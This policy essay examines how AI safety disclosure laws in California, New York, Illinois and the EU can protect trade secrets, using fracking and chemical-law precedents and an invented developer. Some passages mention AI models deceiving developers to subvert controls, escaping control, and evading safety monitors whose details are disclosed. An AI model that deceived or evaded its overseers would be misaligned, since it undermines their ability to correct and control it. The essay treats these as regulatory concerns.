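# Designing mandatory AI safety disclosure that protects legitimate trade secrets

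## What frontier AI developers must report, and what counts as a trade secret

Mandatory AI safety disclosure legally requires the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to describe the dangers those models pose and how they address them. Some of this information goes to the public and some only to government. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a requirement since September 2025, and the European Union has one in its AI Act. These companies compete closely, and some of what they must disclose has commercial value as long as their competitors don't know it. Each law therefore has to specify what a company may withhold, and from whom.

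Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It pays biologists to write several hundred questions about the hardest steps and grade the model's answers. Its engineers train the model to stop refusing such questions and connect it to search and planning tools, because an attacker might do the same. The model outscores most of the specialists who took the same test. Public health agencies and firms that sell synthetic DNA have good reason to want that result, and they can act on it without knowing how the engineers got it. A rival developer wants the engineers' technique, because it took months to work out and much of the skill involved also helps get a model to do work that customers pay for.

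California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer with large revenues that releases a frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the results. The bill does not specify how much of the technique the summary must include.

### Trade secrets and the wider class around them

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because rivals do not have it, and that its holder takes reasonable care to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines it this way, as do the statutes of California and Illinois, which follow the model Uniform Trade Secrets Act. New York never adopted the model law, but its courts consider much the same factors under older judge-made tests. Unlike a patent applicant, the holder of a trade secret does not have to publish the information or persuade an examiner that it is new, and nobody tests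 the claim until a dispute reaches a court or an agency.

Almost anything inside an AI company can meet both conditions. Access controls, confidentiality agreements and logged accounts are routine, so a company can plausibly claim to have taken reasonable care to protect anything behind its login. Value is nearly as easy to show. A handful of developers train similar models by similar methods, so a competitor can save time by learning small details such as the mix of training data, the number of chips, or the test score at which the company becomes concerned. A record of safeguards that broke under testing can also qualify, since a rival that learns which approach failed doesn't have to try it.

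Trade secret law generally doesn't protect information that outsiders can readily find out by lawful means, such as a model's release date, the languages it supports and, once customers can use it, much of its behavior. Outsiders can rerun many tests on a released model, but not on an unreleased version or one that engineers have modified to stop refusing requests. Safety assessments often concern those versions.

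Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that the secrets may also belong to the outside firms that help build and evaluate a developer's models. Developers often license proprietary material from these firms under agreements that forbid disclosure, so a developer may have to breach its contract to comply with the statute. Martinez adds that SB 53 allows redactions (removing specific passages) only in documents that the developer publishes. That reading fits the text, but the incident form sent to the state is short and exempt from the state's public records law. The remaining risk of disclosure depends mostly on how well an agency protects its files.

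Confidential business information (CBI) is everything a company asks a regulator not to publish, including trade secrets. A customer list, a safety team's budget or a planned launch date may all be CBI, but whether each is also a trade secret can depend on the state. New York courts, for example, use older tests that traditionally exclude single events in the life of a business, such as a launch date.

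None of the three state laws defines "trade secret," so this general law would apply in a dispute. In Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the clause on security rules for auditors covers both trade secrets and confidential business information, but the clause on redactions mentions only the former. A confidential launch plan that is not a trade secret could therefore justify banning an auditor from taking notes, but under the text it could not by itself justify redacting a published document.

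### Why the states want the information

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote for the state's governor, took no position on any particular bill. It offered "trust but verify" principles for legislation to reduce material risks while taking account of innovation. SB 53 cites the working group with approval. In the bill's findings, the legislature argues that access to companies' internal research on the effects of their technology would increase public trust, that greater transparency can also improve accountability and competition, and that incident reports let the state monitor models after release. It also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

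*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the underlying problem as an evidence dilemma. A state may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave people open to serious harm if it waits. SB 53 tries to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies hold much of the expertise, they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

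The argument for letting companies set their own safety practices depends on the state verifying what they do. If a company chooses its own safeguards, summarizes its own tests and decides for itself which passages are secret, the state is trusting it at every step and verifying very little. Trade secret rules matter so much to laws of this type because a badly drawn one removes the verification that justified giving companies this discretion.

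### What the three laws require

All three laws use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and the incident involves a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability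 thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Each new model also needs a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer's report contains little more than basic product information, while a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. Developers also send the state two kinds of documents that are not published: summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and reports of critical safety incidents.

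The table compares SB 53 and SB 315 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. California's start date and penalty come from *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins. New York's signing dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

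| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | July 2026 |
| Duties start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same; model must have a link to New York | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million annual revenue | Same | Same |
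| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Public; yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | Public, no later than deployment; large developers add risk summaries | Same | Same; risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summaries of internal-use risk (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | New office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on a schedule it agrees to | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, every three months or on a schedule it agrees to |
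| Critical safety incident (all frontier developers) | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Same New York office, within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief | Same Illinois agency and the Attorney General, within 72 hours of reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Disclosure statement every year |
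| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| State's own report on incidents | Yearly from January 1, 2027 | Yearly from January 1, 2028 | Yearly, first due by January 1, 2029 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In December 2026, only California's duties are in effect. Illinois's will take effect in two stages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). From January 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarize the assessments made under its framework, but the state will not require a framework until a year later. This gap should matter little in practice, because California and New York will require one by January 2027.

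The incident deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the developer has enough information to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the internal inquiry. A company that operates in all three states will probably follow the 72-hour limit everywhere.

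All three define incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model is reportable if it results in death or bodily injury, so copying a frontier model's weights does not by itself trigger the theft provision. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. Deception by a model counts even without injury, but only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

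The bioweapons test is also not an incident, however alarming the score. If the developer releases the model, the public gets a summary of the result. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, the state may receive a summary of any assessment of the risk from that use, and the public receives nothing. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither law explicitly requires specific tests. The duty to summarize applies to assessments the developer has chosen to make under a framework it designed.

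These rules may soon change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, according to the full text in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026), but the proposal is not yet law.

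### Four reasons for withholding

Companies that ask for confidentiality often mix several reasons, and "proprietary and sensitive" can mean any of them. In the bioweapons test, the commercially valuable information is the engineers' technique for getting the model's best performance. The company needs to keep this technique from rivals, but a regulator can read it without harming the company as long as the regulator does not pass it on. The trade secret claim ends once competitors have worked out the technique themselves or a researcher has published something equivalent.

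Publishing a phrase that reliably gets a released model past its safeguards would help attackers, so there is a strong case for keeping it secret until the developer has fixed the flaw. Yet the phrase has little or no commercial value, and rivals are among the people who most need to know it, because their models may have the same weakness. A trade secret rule would keep the warning from those rivals, and it might not protect the phrase at all, because the phrase has so little commercial value. Whoever judges such a claim needs to know what an attacker could do with the information, which security specialists and biologists can assess better than an expert on competition. All three state laws list cybersecurity, public safety and national security separately from trade secrets. Some items, above all model weights, are both valuable and dangerous. For these, it is worth recording the two grounds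 for secrecy separately, because one can lapse while the other still applies.

Privacy protects people other than the company. If an incident began in a customer's conversation with a chatbot, the log may contain the customer's name and medical history. The developer has no right to waive the customer's interest in privacy, which, unlike the value of a trade secret, does not depend on keeping the information from competitors. The developer can usually fix the problem easily by removing whatever identifies the person and releasing the rest. The redaction clauses do not list privacy as a separate ground, so a developer would have to rely on the part that allows redactions required by another law.

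Embarrassment and legal liability are harder cases because the company's loss is real. For example, a company could lose customers and face lawsuits if published meeting minutes showed that executives had released a model after their own staff reported that its safeguards failed half the time. But a trade secret is valuable because rivals can't use it, and this loss would come from people learning the truth about the product. None of the three state laws lists embarrassment or liability as a ground for redaction.

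A company could reasonably argue that a passage about a failed safeguard is a trade secret, since failures can be trade secrets too and a competitor might learn which safeguards not to build. The company should be allowed to withhold the safeguard's design, which may have commercial value, but should have to disclose that the safeguard failed half the time and that it knew. Disclosing this would give a competitor almost no help in building a better one.

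### What each mistake costs

When a regulator or a careless rule exposes a real trade secret, the company that paid for the work loses its lead and its competitors get the benefit free. Companies that expect this will spend less on such work. This argument for secrecy is strongest for training methods and weaker for safety tests, because the public gains if every developer copies the best available test for weapons knowledge, though somebody still has to pay for inventing it. If the test questions are published, later models may also be trained on them, after which a high score means little.

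Leaks also damage the reporting system. The state laws require summaries of assessments that developers largely design for themselves, so a company that fears exposure can test less, or describe its tests more vaguely, and still file a summary. The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements, but that prohibition does not cover a failure to run a test. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show how often this happens.

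The opposite mistake, reporting too little, leaves a hazard in place and hides it from people who could have acted. Another developer does not check its own model for the same flaw, and a software maintainer does not patch the hole. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues could cite models that had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of code for the Ruby programming language, which OpenAI did not report. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about the scope of the European reporting duty may partly explain why. If so, the information stayed hidden without anyone needing to claim it was a trade secret.

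A regulator is more likely to hear about a trade secret it wrongly published than a hazard it wrongly kept hidden. A company whose secret leaks usually finds out, can estimate the loss and has lawyers to pursue it. People exposed to a hidden hazard can't object to a redaction if they don't know what it covers, so a regulator that only responds to complaints will drift toward secrecy. The one sound argument for caution is that an agency can release withheld information a month later but can't recall it once published. That argument holds only when a month's delay would do little harm. For an imminent risk to life, all three states give developers 24 hours to report.

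## Sorting information by who needs it

A regulator that must either publish a whole safety assessment or keep all of it secret will get some part of it wrong. The write-up of a bioweapons test contains a score that DNA suppliers can act on and a technique that mainly interests competitors. It makes more sense to split the document into items and ask five questions about each:

1. Which decision depends on this item?
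2. Who makes that decision?
3. What would a rival gain by reading it?
4. What would an attacker gain?
5. How fast does the secret lose its value?

It helps to ask what decision a piece of information would inform before asking what harm its disclosure could do. A company knows far more than its regulator about that harm, so a discussion that starts there will probably drift toward secrecy. Starting with the decision also identifies information that nobody outside the company needs. The regulator should not collect that information, so that it can't leak it.

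The answers indicate which access tier an item belongs in. An item can be made public if rivals and attackers would gain little from it. Otherwise it goes to the smallest group that includes whoever makes the decision. Material needed to judge whether a safeguard works goes to secure reviewers, outside experts with the technical skill to assess it, who read it under confidentiality and security rules. Material that bears only on whether to order a company to change something goes to the regulator, which has the legal power to give the order and may also read whatever the reviewers read. If too many people need an item for it to stay secret, someone has to rewrite it until it is safe to publish. The answer about lost value sets the date when the item moves to a wider tier.

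### An invented developer

Wexcombe AI is an invented company that sells access to a chatbot and uses a stronger, unreleased model to write much of the company's code. It has tested both models to see whether they could help someone develop biological weapons.

| Item | Decision, and who makes it | Rival's gain | Attacker's gain | Life of the secret | Access tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-test scores | Whether to tighten screening of orders: DNA suppliers, health agencies | Small | Small; shows which model to try | Until the next model | Public |
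| Test method | Whether the scores mean anything: technical experts | Large; the technique also improves products | Large if it includes the questions | About a year; longer for the questions | Secure reviewers; outline to the public |
| Safeguard design | Whether the safeguards would hold: technical experts | Moderate | Large | Until a redesign | Secure reviewers; types of safeguard to the public |
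| Classifier thresholds (the scores at which a filter blocks a request) | Whether the filter lets too much through: technical experts | Small | Large; requests can stay just below the line | Until the next reset | Secure reviewers |
| Share of computing used internally | Whether to inspect internal use: regulator | Large; reveals research strategy | Small | Two or three quarters | Regulator; a range to the public six months later |
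| Training-data sources | Whether to bring a claim: copyright holders. Whether dangerous material went in: regulator | Moderate; large for the exact mix | Moderate; shows where to plant corrupted text | Short for public websites, years for licensed data | Main sources to the public; exact mix to the regulator |
| Model weights | None that requires a copy | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | Until an equal model is free to download | None; the company keeps them |
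| Incident history | Whether to order a fix or warn others: regulator | Small | Moderate until the fix | Weeks | Regulator at once; public after the fix |
| Staffing of safety teams | Whether to trust the company's promises: customers, legislators | Small for headcount; names help recruiters | Names help impostors | Until the next reorganization | Headcount to the public; the company keeps the names |
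| Known failures | Whether to check other models: other developers. Whether to limit use: customers | Small | Large until the fix | Until the fix | Secure reviewers and regulator at once; public after the fix |

Only the scores, the thresholds and the weights each stay in a single tier. Every other item either splits into a part that outsiders can use and a part that would help a rival or an attacker, or moves to a different tier on a set date. A company that claims secrecy for "our safeguards" as a whole has not done this sorting.

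Wexcombe would probably contest the first row. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) offer regulators a partial reply in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They study algorithms that make decisions about people, such as screening job applicants, and argue that publishing error rates and the distribution of outcomes raises no legitimate trade secret concern. The same argument applies to weapons tests with respect to rivals, but a high score also shows an attacker which model to target. If the model has been released, the score helps the attacker little, because they can try the model themselves. A breakdown of the score by each step of making a pathogen would help them more, so it should go only to the reviewers.

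Training data is harder to classify. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, point out that the legal tests for trade secrets suit bounded know-how better than a huge, diffuse collection of text from public sources. Wexcombe therefore has a weak trade secret claim over having copied a well-known website and a stronger one over the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

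The last row shows a problem with any system of tiers. Other developers need to hear about a failure before Wexcombe has fixed it, but they belong to none of the three groups. The regulator must be able to send them a warning that describes the weakness without revealing the phrase that exploits it.

### A published ladder

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a four-level scale for sorting safety evidence. At the first and most open level, researchers publish their code, data, evaluation procedure and overall results. At the second, they publish the same things but remove dangerous prompts, weights or attack details, and log the reason. At the third, they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders who will try to replicate or break the result. At the fourth, they disclose that the material exists and why they are withholding it, then release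 it once the risk has fallen.

Navaie wrote this for research papers, so a statute would need to adapt it. The most restrictive level specifies when information is released and the vetted-access level specifies who receives it, but a regulator will often want to set both. For example, Wexcombe's figure for internal computing should go to the regulator now and to the public in six months.

The procedure for restricting items may be more useful than the levels themselves. A review committee that restricts an item has to record who could misuse it, how much harm is plausible, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies, and when the restriction will next be reviewed. A public log names the committee members and the categories of material they withheld. Anyone can challenge a restriction, which triggers a second review by a committee in which at least half the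 members took no part in the original decision. The review date is the easiest part for a regulator to copy. Without one, a restriction that made sense while a flaw was unfixed can stay in place for years after the flaw is fixed.

### Reshaping information so that less is secret

Delaying disclosure works when rivals need current figures but other readers only need to see the trend. Rivals can learn little about what Wexcombe is planning today from a six-month-old figure for its internal computing, but a researcher can still use a series of these figures to see how quickly the company is automating its own work. DNA suppliers, however, need a model's weapons-test score by the day the model is released.

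A published range hides the exact figure, but its usefulness depends on where the boundaries fall. Suppose the regulator would inspect any company that devotes more than half its computing to internal use. If the company publishes a range of 40 to 60 percent, people can't tell whether an inspection is due. They could tell if the only two ranges were "up to 50 percent" and "above 50 percent", and they would learn less about the exact figure. The rule should set the ranges in advance, because a company that chooses its own can hide an unfavorable figure in a wide one.

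Aggregation combines figures from several companies, as a state does when it publishes a yearly count of incidents. It protects companies poorly in an industry with so few of them. If a total covers two developers, each can subtract its own number to learn the other's. A total also hides a developer whose record is much worse than the rest.

The remaining method is to disclose a fact without identifying its source. A regulator could publish a list of every way safeguards failed last year without naming the companies involved. Engineers at other companies could then check their own products for each failure, and rivals would learn nothing about any particular product. The list would not help a customer decide whether to stop using Wexcombe's chatbot, and it would not hide the source if only one company sells the kind of product that failed. Oil and gas companies in the United States have used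 this method on a large scale for a decade, which provides evidence of how it performs.

### What happened when FracFocus separated ingredients from products

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, frees oil and gas by forcing water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. People who live near a well want to know what to test their water for, but the firms that sell the chemical products want to keep their recipes from competitors. Since 2011 companies have reported what they inject in each job to FracFocus, an online registry developed by the Groundwater Protection Council and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission. Many states require this reporting.

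The traditional form for reporting fracking chemicals lists each product with its ingredients beneath it. The registry's "systems approach" puts the products in one list and all their chemicals in another. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) illustrates this with HAI-404M, a corrosion inhibitor that contains methanol, isopropanol and several other chemicals. A neighbor who reads the new form still learns that methanol went down the well, but a competitor can't tell that it came from the inhibitor. On either form, a company can mark a chemical as proprietary and leave out its identity.

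FracFocus said readers could not work out which ingredients were in which product, but the industry was less sure. According to Trellis' *Baker Hughes clues reveals formerly secret frack chemicals*, Baker Hughes adopted the format, while its competitor Halliburton strongly objected to a government task force's view that the remaining risk to secrets was "very low."

In early results, withholding rates were four times lower under the systems approach, according to Konschnik and Dayalu's *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (2016), which analyzed 96,449 forms from March 2011 to April 2015. But companies in general withheld more information over the same period. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* gives the study's overall withholding rate as 16.5 percent from 2013 onward, compared with 11 percent in an earlier federal analysis.

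But very few companies had tried the new format. In 2016 FracFocus made it the default, and Trickey and colleagues measured the share of forms that withheld at least one ingredient before and after the change, using 108,137 forms.

| Period | Systems approach | Traditional form |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change (1,036 systems forms, 72,863 traditional) | 56% | 91% |
| July to September 2016 | 76% | 93% |
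| October to December 2018 | 88% | 85% |

Self-selection probably explains part of the early gap, since companies that volunteer for a disclosure format are likely to be those already willing to disclose. The format may also have had some effect. The rate fell from 92 percent to 78 percent among the 33 companies that switched completely, but only from 98 percent to 95 percent among the 50 that never switched. By the end of 2018, however, the advantage had disappeared.

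How much companies appear to withhold depends on the measure. In *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemical Disclosure Policy and Data Analysis*, Hill, Yadav and Khan (2021) found that in 2019 companies withheld on average 0.044 percent of the fluid by mass on the new systems forms, against 0.132 percent on traditional forms. This is consistent with nearly every company still withholding something, since those using the new format withheld less of the fluid. Neither measure shows how dangerous the withheld ingredients are, because counting forms treats one missing ingredient the same as a dozen, and measuring mass treats a ton of coated sand as more important than a few pounds of something toxic.

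Secrecy also kept growing overall. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of forms with at least one secrecy claim rose from 79.3 percent in 2014 to 87.5 percent in 2022. The mass of material withheld rose from 728 million to 2.96 billion pounds, although the number of fracturing jobs fell by more than half. Part of the increase came from larger jobs, and part from companies claiming secrecy for the sand and other solids that hold the fractures open.

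Virginia and California, the only two states where every form in the later period used the systems approach, offer the most useful comparison for someone drafting a rule. Companies withheld an ingredient on 139 of 281 forms in Virginia and on none of 370 in California. California had its own reporting system, which required companies to give the state every ingredient even if they claimed a trade secret. Two states with few wells can't settle the matter, and Underhill and colleagues note that companies can still obtain trade secret status in California by other routes. Still, the pattern makes sense. Separating ingredients from products removes a good reason for secrecy, but companies that can still write "proprietary" on the form may keep doing so out of habit or caution.

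A legislature that borrows the method for AI failures should therefore also require companies to send the regulator the linked version. Konschnik and Dayalu recommended something similar. Under their proposal, states would keep the power to ask for a particular product's ingredients, which a crew at a well fire or spill may need.

Incomplete disclosure can still be useful. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities*, found that water quality, measured by salts characteristic of fracking, improved significantly after states introduced disclosure rules for the industry. Companies may behave better when outsiders can see most of what they do.

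### Models that a developer uses internally

Information about Wexcombe's unreleased model is harder to sort than information about its chatbot because outsiders cannot test the model and have to rely on what the company reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of disclosures for internally deployed models. The paper counts a model as internally deployed if it does work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use it too.

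For capabilities, Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how an internal model relates to released ones, how it scores on a few public benchmarks, what share of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones, and where it is far ahead of anything the public can use. Competitors could learn from this that a new training run has taken place. They might also speed up their own internal work if they learn that a rival has shifted computing toward internal models, which would harm the public in a way that a trade secret claim doesn't capture. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators about a model's family first and the public after a short delay. They would also replace raw computing figures with normalized ones and use confidential reports where no safe summary exists.

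The usage category covers the tasks the model performs, how long it works without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A detailed answer could reveal a workflow that rivals would copy, so the developer might publish only "coding assistance" and give the specifics to trusted outsiders. Charnock and colleagues concede that no format removes the risk to a developer's reputation if hardly anyone checks the model's work. But the state laws do not include embarrassment among the grounds for secrecy, so that risk does not justify withholding the answer.

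On safety mitigations, they distinguish between training that shapes a model's behavior and safeguards that catch particular violations. Describing the training seldom exposes a specific weakness, but describing a monitor can show an attacker how to evade it, and that attacker may be the model itself. They would send such details to outside experts through secure file systems. As an example of the benefit, they cite David Rein of the evaluation organization METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

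Governance information includes prohibited uses, who has access, how staff can raise concerns and how often the company revises its rules. A company that has to publish what it finds may avoid looking closely at its own practices. Charnock and colleagues answer that reviewers can agree to keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality may well produce franker conversations, but it also hides embarrassing facts, and it is hard to justify unless the regulator receives them.

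If a regulator can ask for only a few things, one proposal would start with the troubling behaviors a developer monitors for and how it plans to respond, the gap between its internal and public models, the mitigations in place, and the share of training changes that humans review. The proposal calls for a new report after any significant change and at least every 90 days. It would let developers decide what to make public until the risks of disclosure are clearer. But developers have the most to gain from secrecy, and a regulator could make that decision instead, using the same five questions.

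### The European Union's full report and public summary

The European Union already divides much of this information by audience. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give technical documentation on request to the AI Office, which regulates these models. The provider must also give companies that build on the model the information they need to integrate it lawfully, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out how to meet the first two duties.

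The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the same code requires much more for the most capable models. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company that has signed the code sends the AI Office a full report by the time it releases such a model. The report has to justify the decision to proceed, give all the relevant test results, and explain how the testers got the model's best performance. It also covers the limits of each safeguard and the company's broad plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The three American state laws mostly require summaries, even in the documents that only officials read.

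Incident reports follow the same approach. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Unlike in the American states, copying a model's weights counts as a breach even if no one is injured. A signatory may redact an incident report only to comply with other EU law.

The public gets far less information than the regulator. Signatories publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken a safeguard. They don't have to publish any model report for a model that meets the code's test of being as safe as an existing one. Europeans could therefore learn less than Californians, even though the European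 regulator knows much more.

Companies are willing to send the full report partly because of the confidentiality duty in the EU AI Act's *Article 78*. Officials and everyone else who applies the Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, so they can still reach the other developers in the last row of Wexcombe's table. It also exempts the lawful disclosures listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as those that protect a recognized legitimate interest.

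Article 78 binds the people who receive information and gives a company no general right to withhold it from them, though a company could argue that a particular request goes beyond what is strictly necessary. The deletion rule leaves less for a hacker to steal from the AI Office, but a later investigator may have to depend on the company's own copy. The code partly addresses this by having signatories keep their main documentation for at least ten years after release.

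### When a summary leaves out what matters

Every method of reshaping information lets someone choose what to omit. Suppose Wexcombe's weapons test has five stages, and the company becomes concerned at a score of 70 percent. The model averages 62 percent but scores 94 percent on the hardest stage, and Wexcombe publishes only the average. The summary is accurate and contains no secrets, but a health agency that relies on it will do the wrong thing.

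Margoni and King see this danger in the template that the European Commission issued in 2025 for summaries of training content. They think it leaves too many choices to companies, relies on narrative description and makes individual datasets hard to identify. The summary is meant largely to help copyright holders enforce their rights, which an author can't do if she can't tell whether a dataset containing her book was used. Cofone and Strandburg favor high-level descriptions in some settings, but they accept that a company can say its algorithm takes account of fairness without revealing whether the training data favored one group.

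The rule can partly solve this by specifying what the summary must contain. Wexcombe would have to publish the highest stage score and the average, the number of attempts the model had, and whether the testers had turned off its refusals. It would not have to name the stage, so an attacker would get little help. If the stage is obtaining DNA, the regulator can tell the suppliers directly.

A list of required figures can't prevent every misleading omission, so someone who has read the full record must also read the summary and check whether it would lead to the same decision. The EU code gives the AI Office some of the evidence it needs for this check by requiring signatories to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. The code doesn't require anyone to compare the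 public summary with the full report.

Even the full record is mostly the company's own account. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks of an internal model if no outsider can examine it. They cite a 2026 exercise in which four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their strongest unreleased or internal systems. Evaluators with that kind of access can discover that the company ran a test badly or never ran it, which they couldn't learn by comparing two documents.

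## Defining what may never be withheld

When a rule requires a company to publish safety information, the company can object that the information is a trade secret. A legislature has to decide in advance whether that objection succeeds. It can let companies withhold every genuine trade secret, or it can name safety information that they must publish even if it is a trade secret. The first option is easier to defend in court, but it can let companies withhold the information that a hospital or a customer most needs.

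When Congress regulated industrial chemicals in 1976, it specified which information could never be withheld. Companies, officials and environmental groups have argued about the wording ever since.

### Safety studies under the chemicals law

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects information from companies that make or import chemicals. Section 14(a) bars the agency from disclosing these companies' trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. Section 14(b) (15 U.S.C. § 2613(b)) lifts that ban for health and safety studies. The exception covers chemicals already on sale and those for which the Act requires testing or advance notice, but generally not chemicals used only for research. An AI law should not copy this research exclusion, because a developer can use a model heavily inside the company before selling anything.

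EPA's *CBI Claims and Reviews Under TSCA* explains that two kinds of information stay protected even inside a study: anything that discloses how a company makes or processes the chemical, and the proportion of each substance in a mixture. A paint maker can hide how much of a solvent is in its paint, but not a finding that the solvent damages the liver.

The closest equivalents in AI are the training method and the proportions of the training data. Both are reasonable exceptions, though a developer could stretch the exception for training methods. Testers often train a model further to find out what it can do, so the developer could argue that any description of the test reveals a process for making models. The exception should cover only the technique itself, so that the results and test conditions must still be disclosed.

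Removing confidentiality does not guarantee publication. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019), who argue for the industry's reading, pointed out that section 14(b) provides only that the ban "does not prohibit" disclosure. A federal appeals court later took a similar view in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Edwards, 2024), holding that TSCA allows EPA to release nonconfidential information but does not generally require it. Someone who files a freedom of information request is in a stronger position, because EPA can't withhold a study on trade secret grounds. That route would not work for the incident reports and internal-use summaries that AI developers send to the states, since all three state laws exempt them from public records requests. A legislature that wants a fact made public therefore has to specify who must publish it and when.

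The same case shows why the definition of a study matters. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, argued that a "health and safety study" was the whole document a company submits. EPA's 2023 rule let companies remove their own names, the name of any closely affiliated laboratory that ran the tests, and material about product development, marketing and costs. The group warned in its brief that narrow definitions invite companies to withhold relevant information, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *DC Circuit Court Rules on CBI in TSCA Reporting* (2025). It also argued that readers would find it harder to judge a study's reliability.

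The court sided with EPA. Edwards read "study" to mean the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data behind it, and added that information does not become part of a study just because the public finds it useful. A company's product plans, for example, are not part of a test of whether a chemical kills water fleas.

This reading of the statute is sensible, but it lets a company withhold the fact that its own laboratory produced a reassuring result, which anyone deciding whether to trust that result would want to know. An AI law that required companies to disclose only "the evaluation" could likewise let a developer hide that its own staff ran the test, so the law should list who ran the test among the facts that a company must publish.

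### The dispute over the chemical's name

EPA's regulations have long treated a chemical's identity as part of any study of it or of the underlying data. But for new chemicals, the agency let companies substitute a generic name if readers could interpret the study without the real one. In May 2010 EPA became stricter, declaring that Congress had generally intended people to be able to find out which chemicals these studies covered.

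*TSCA Protects Confidential Chemical Identities In Health and Safety Studies From Disclosure* (Duvall and Franz, 2012) sets out the industry's case. Duvall was a lawyer in private practice, and Franz worked for the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. They argued that Congress wanted to release information about a chemical's effects, and that other parts of TSCA showed a consistent concern for protecting confidential chemical identities. They also pointed to five other federal laws, passed between 1972 and 1986, that all require disclosure of health information about chemicals but protect confidential identities.

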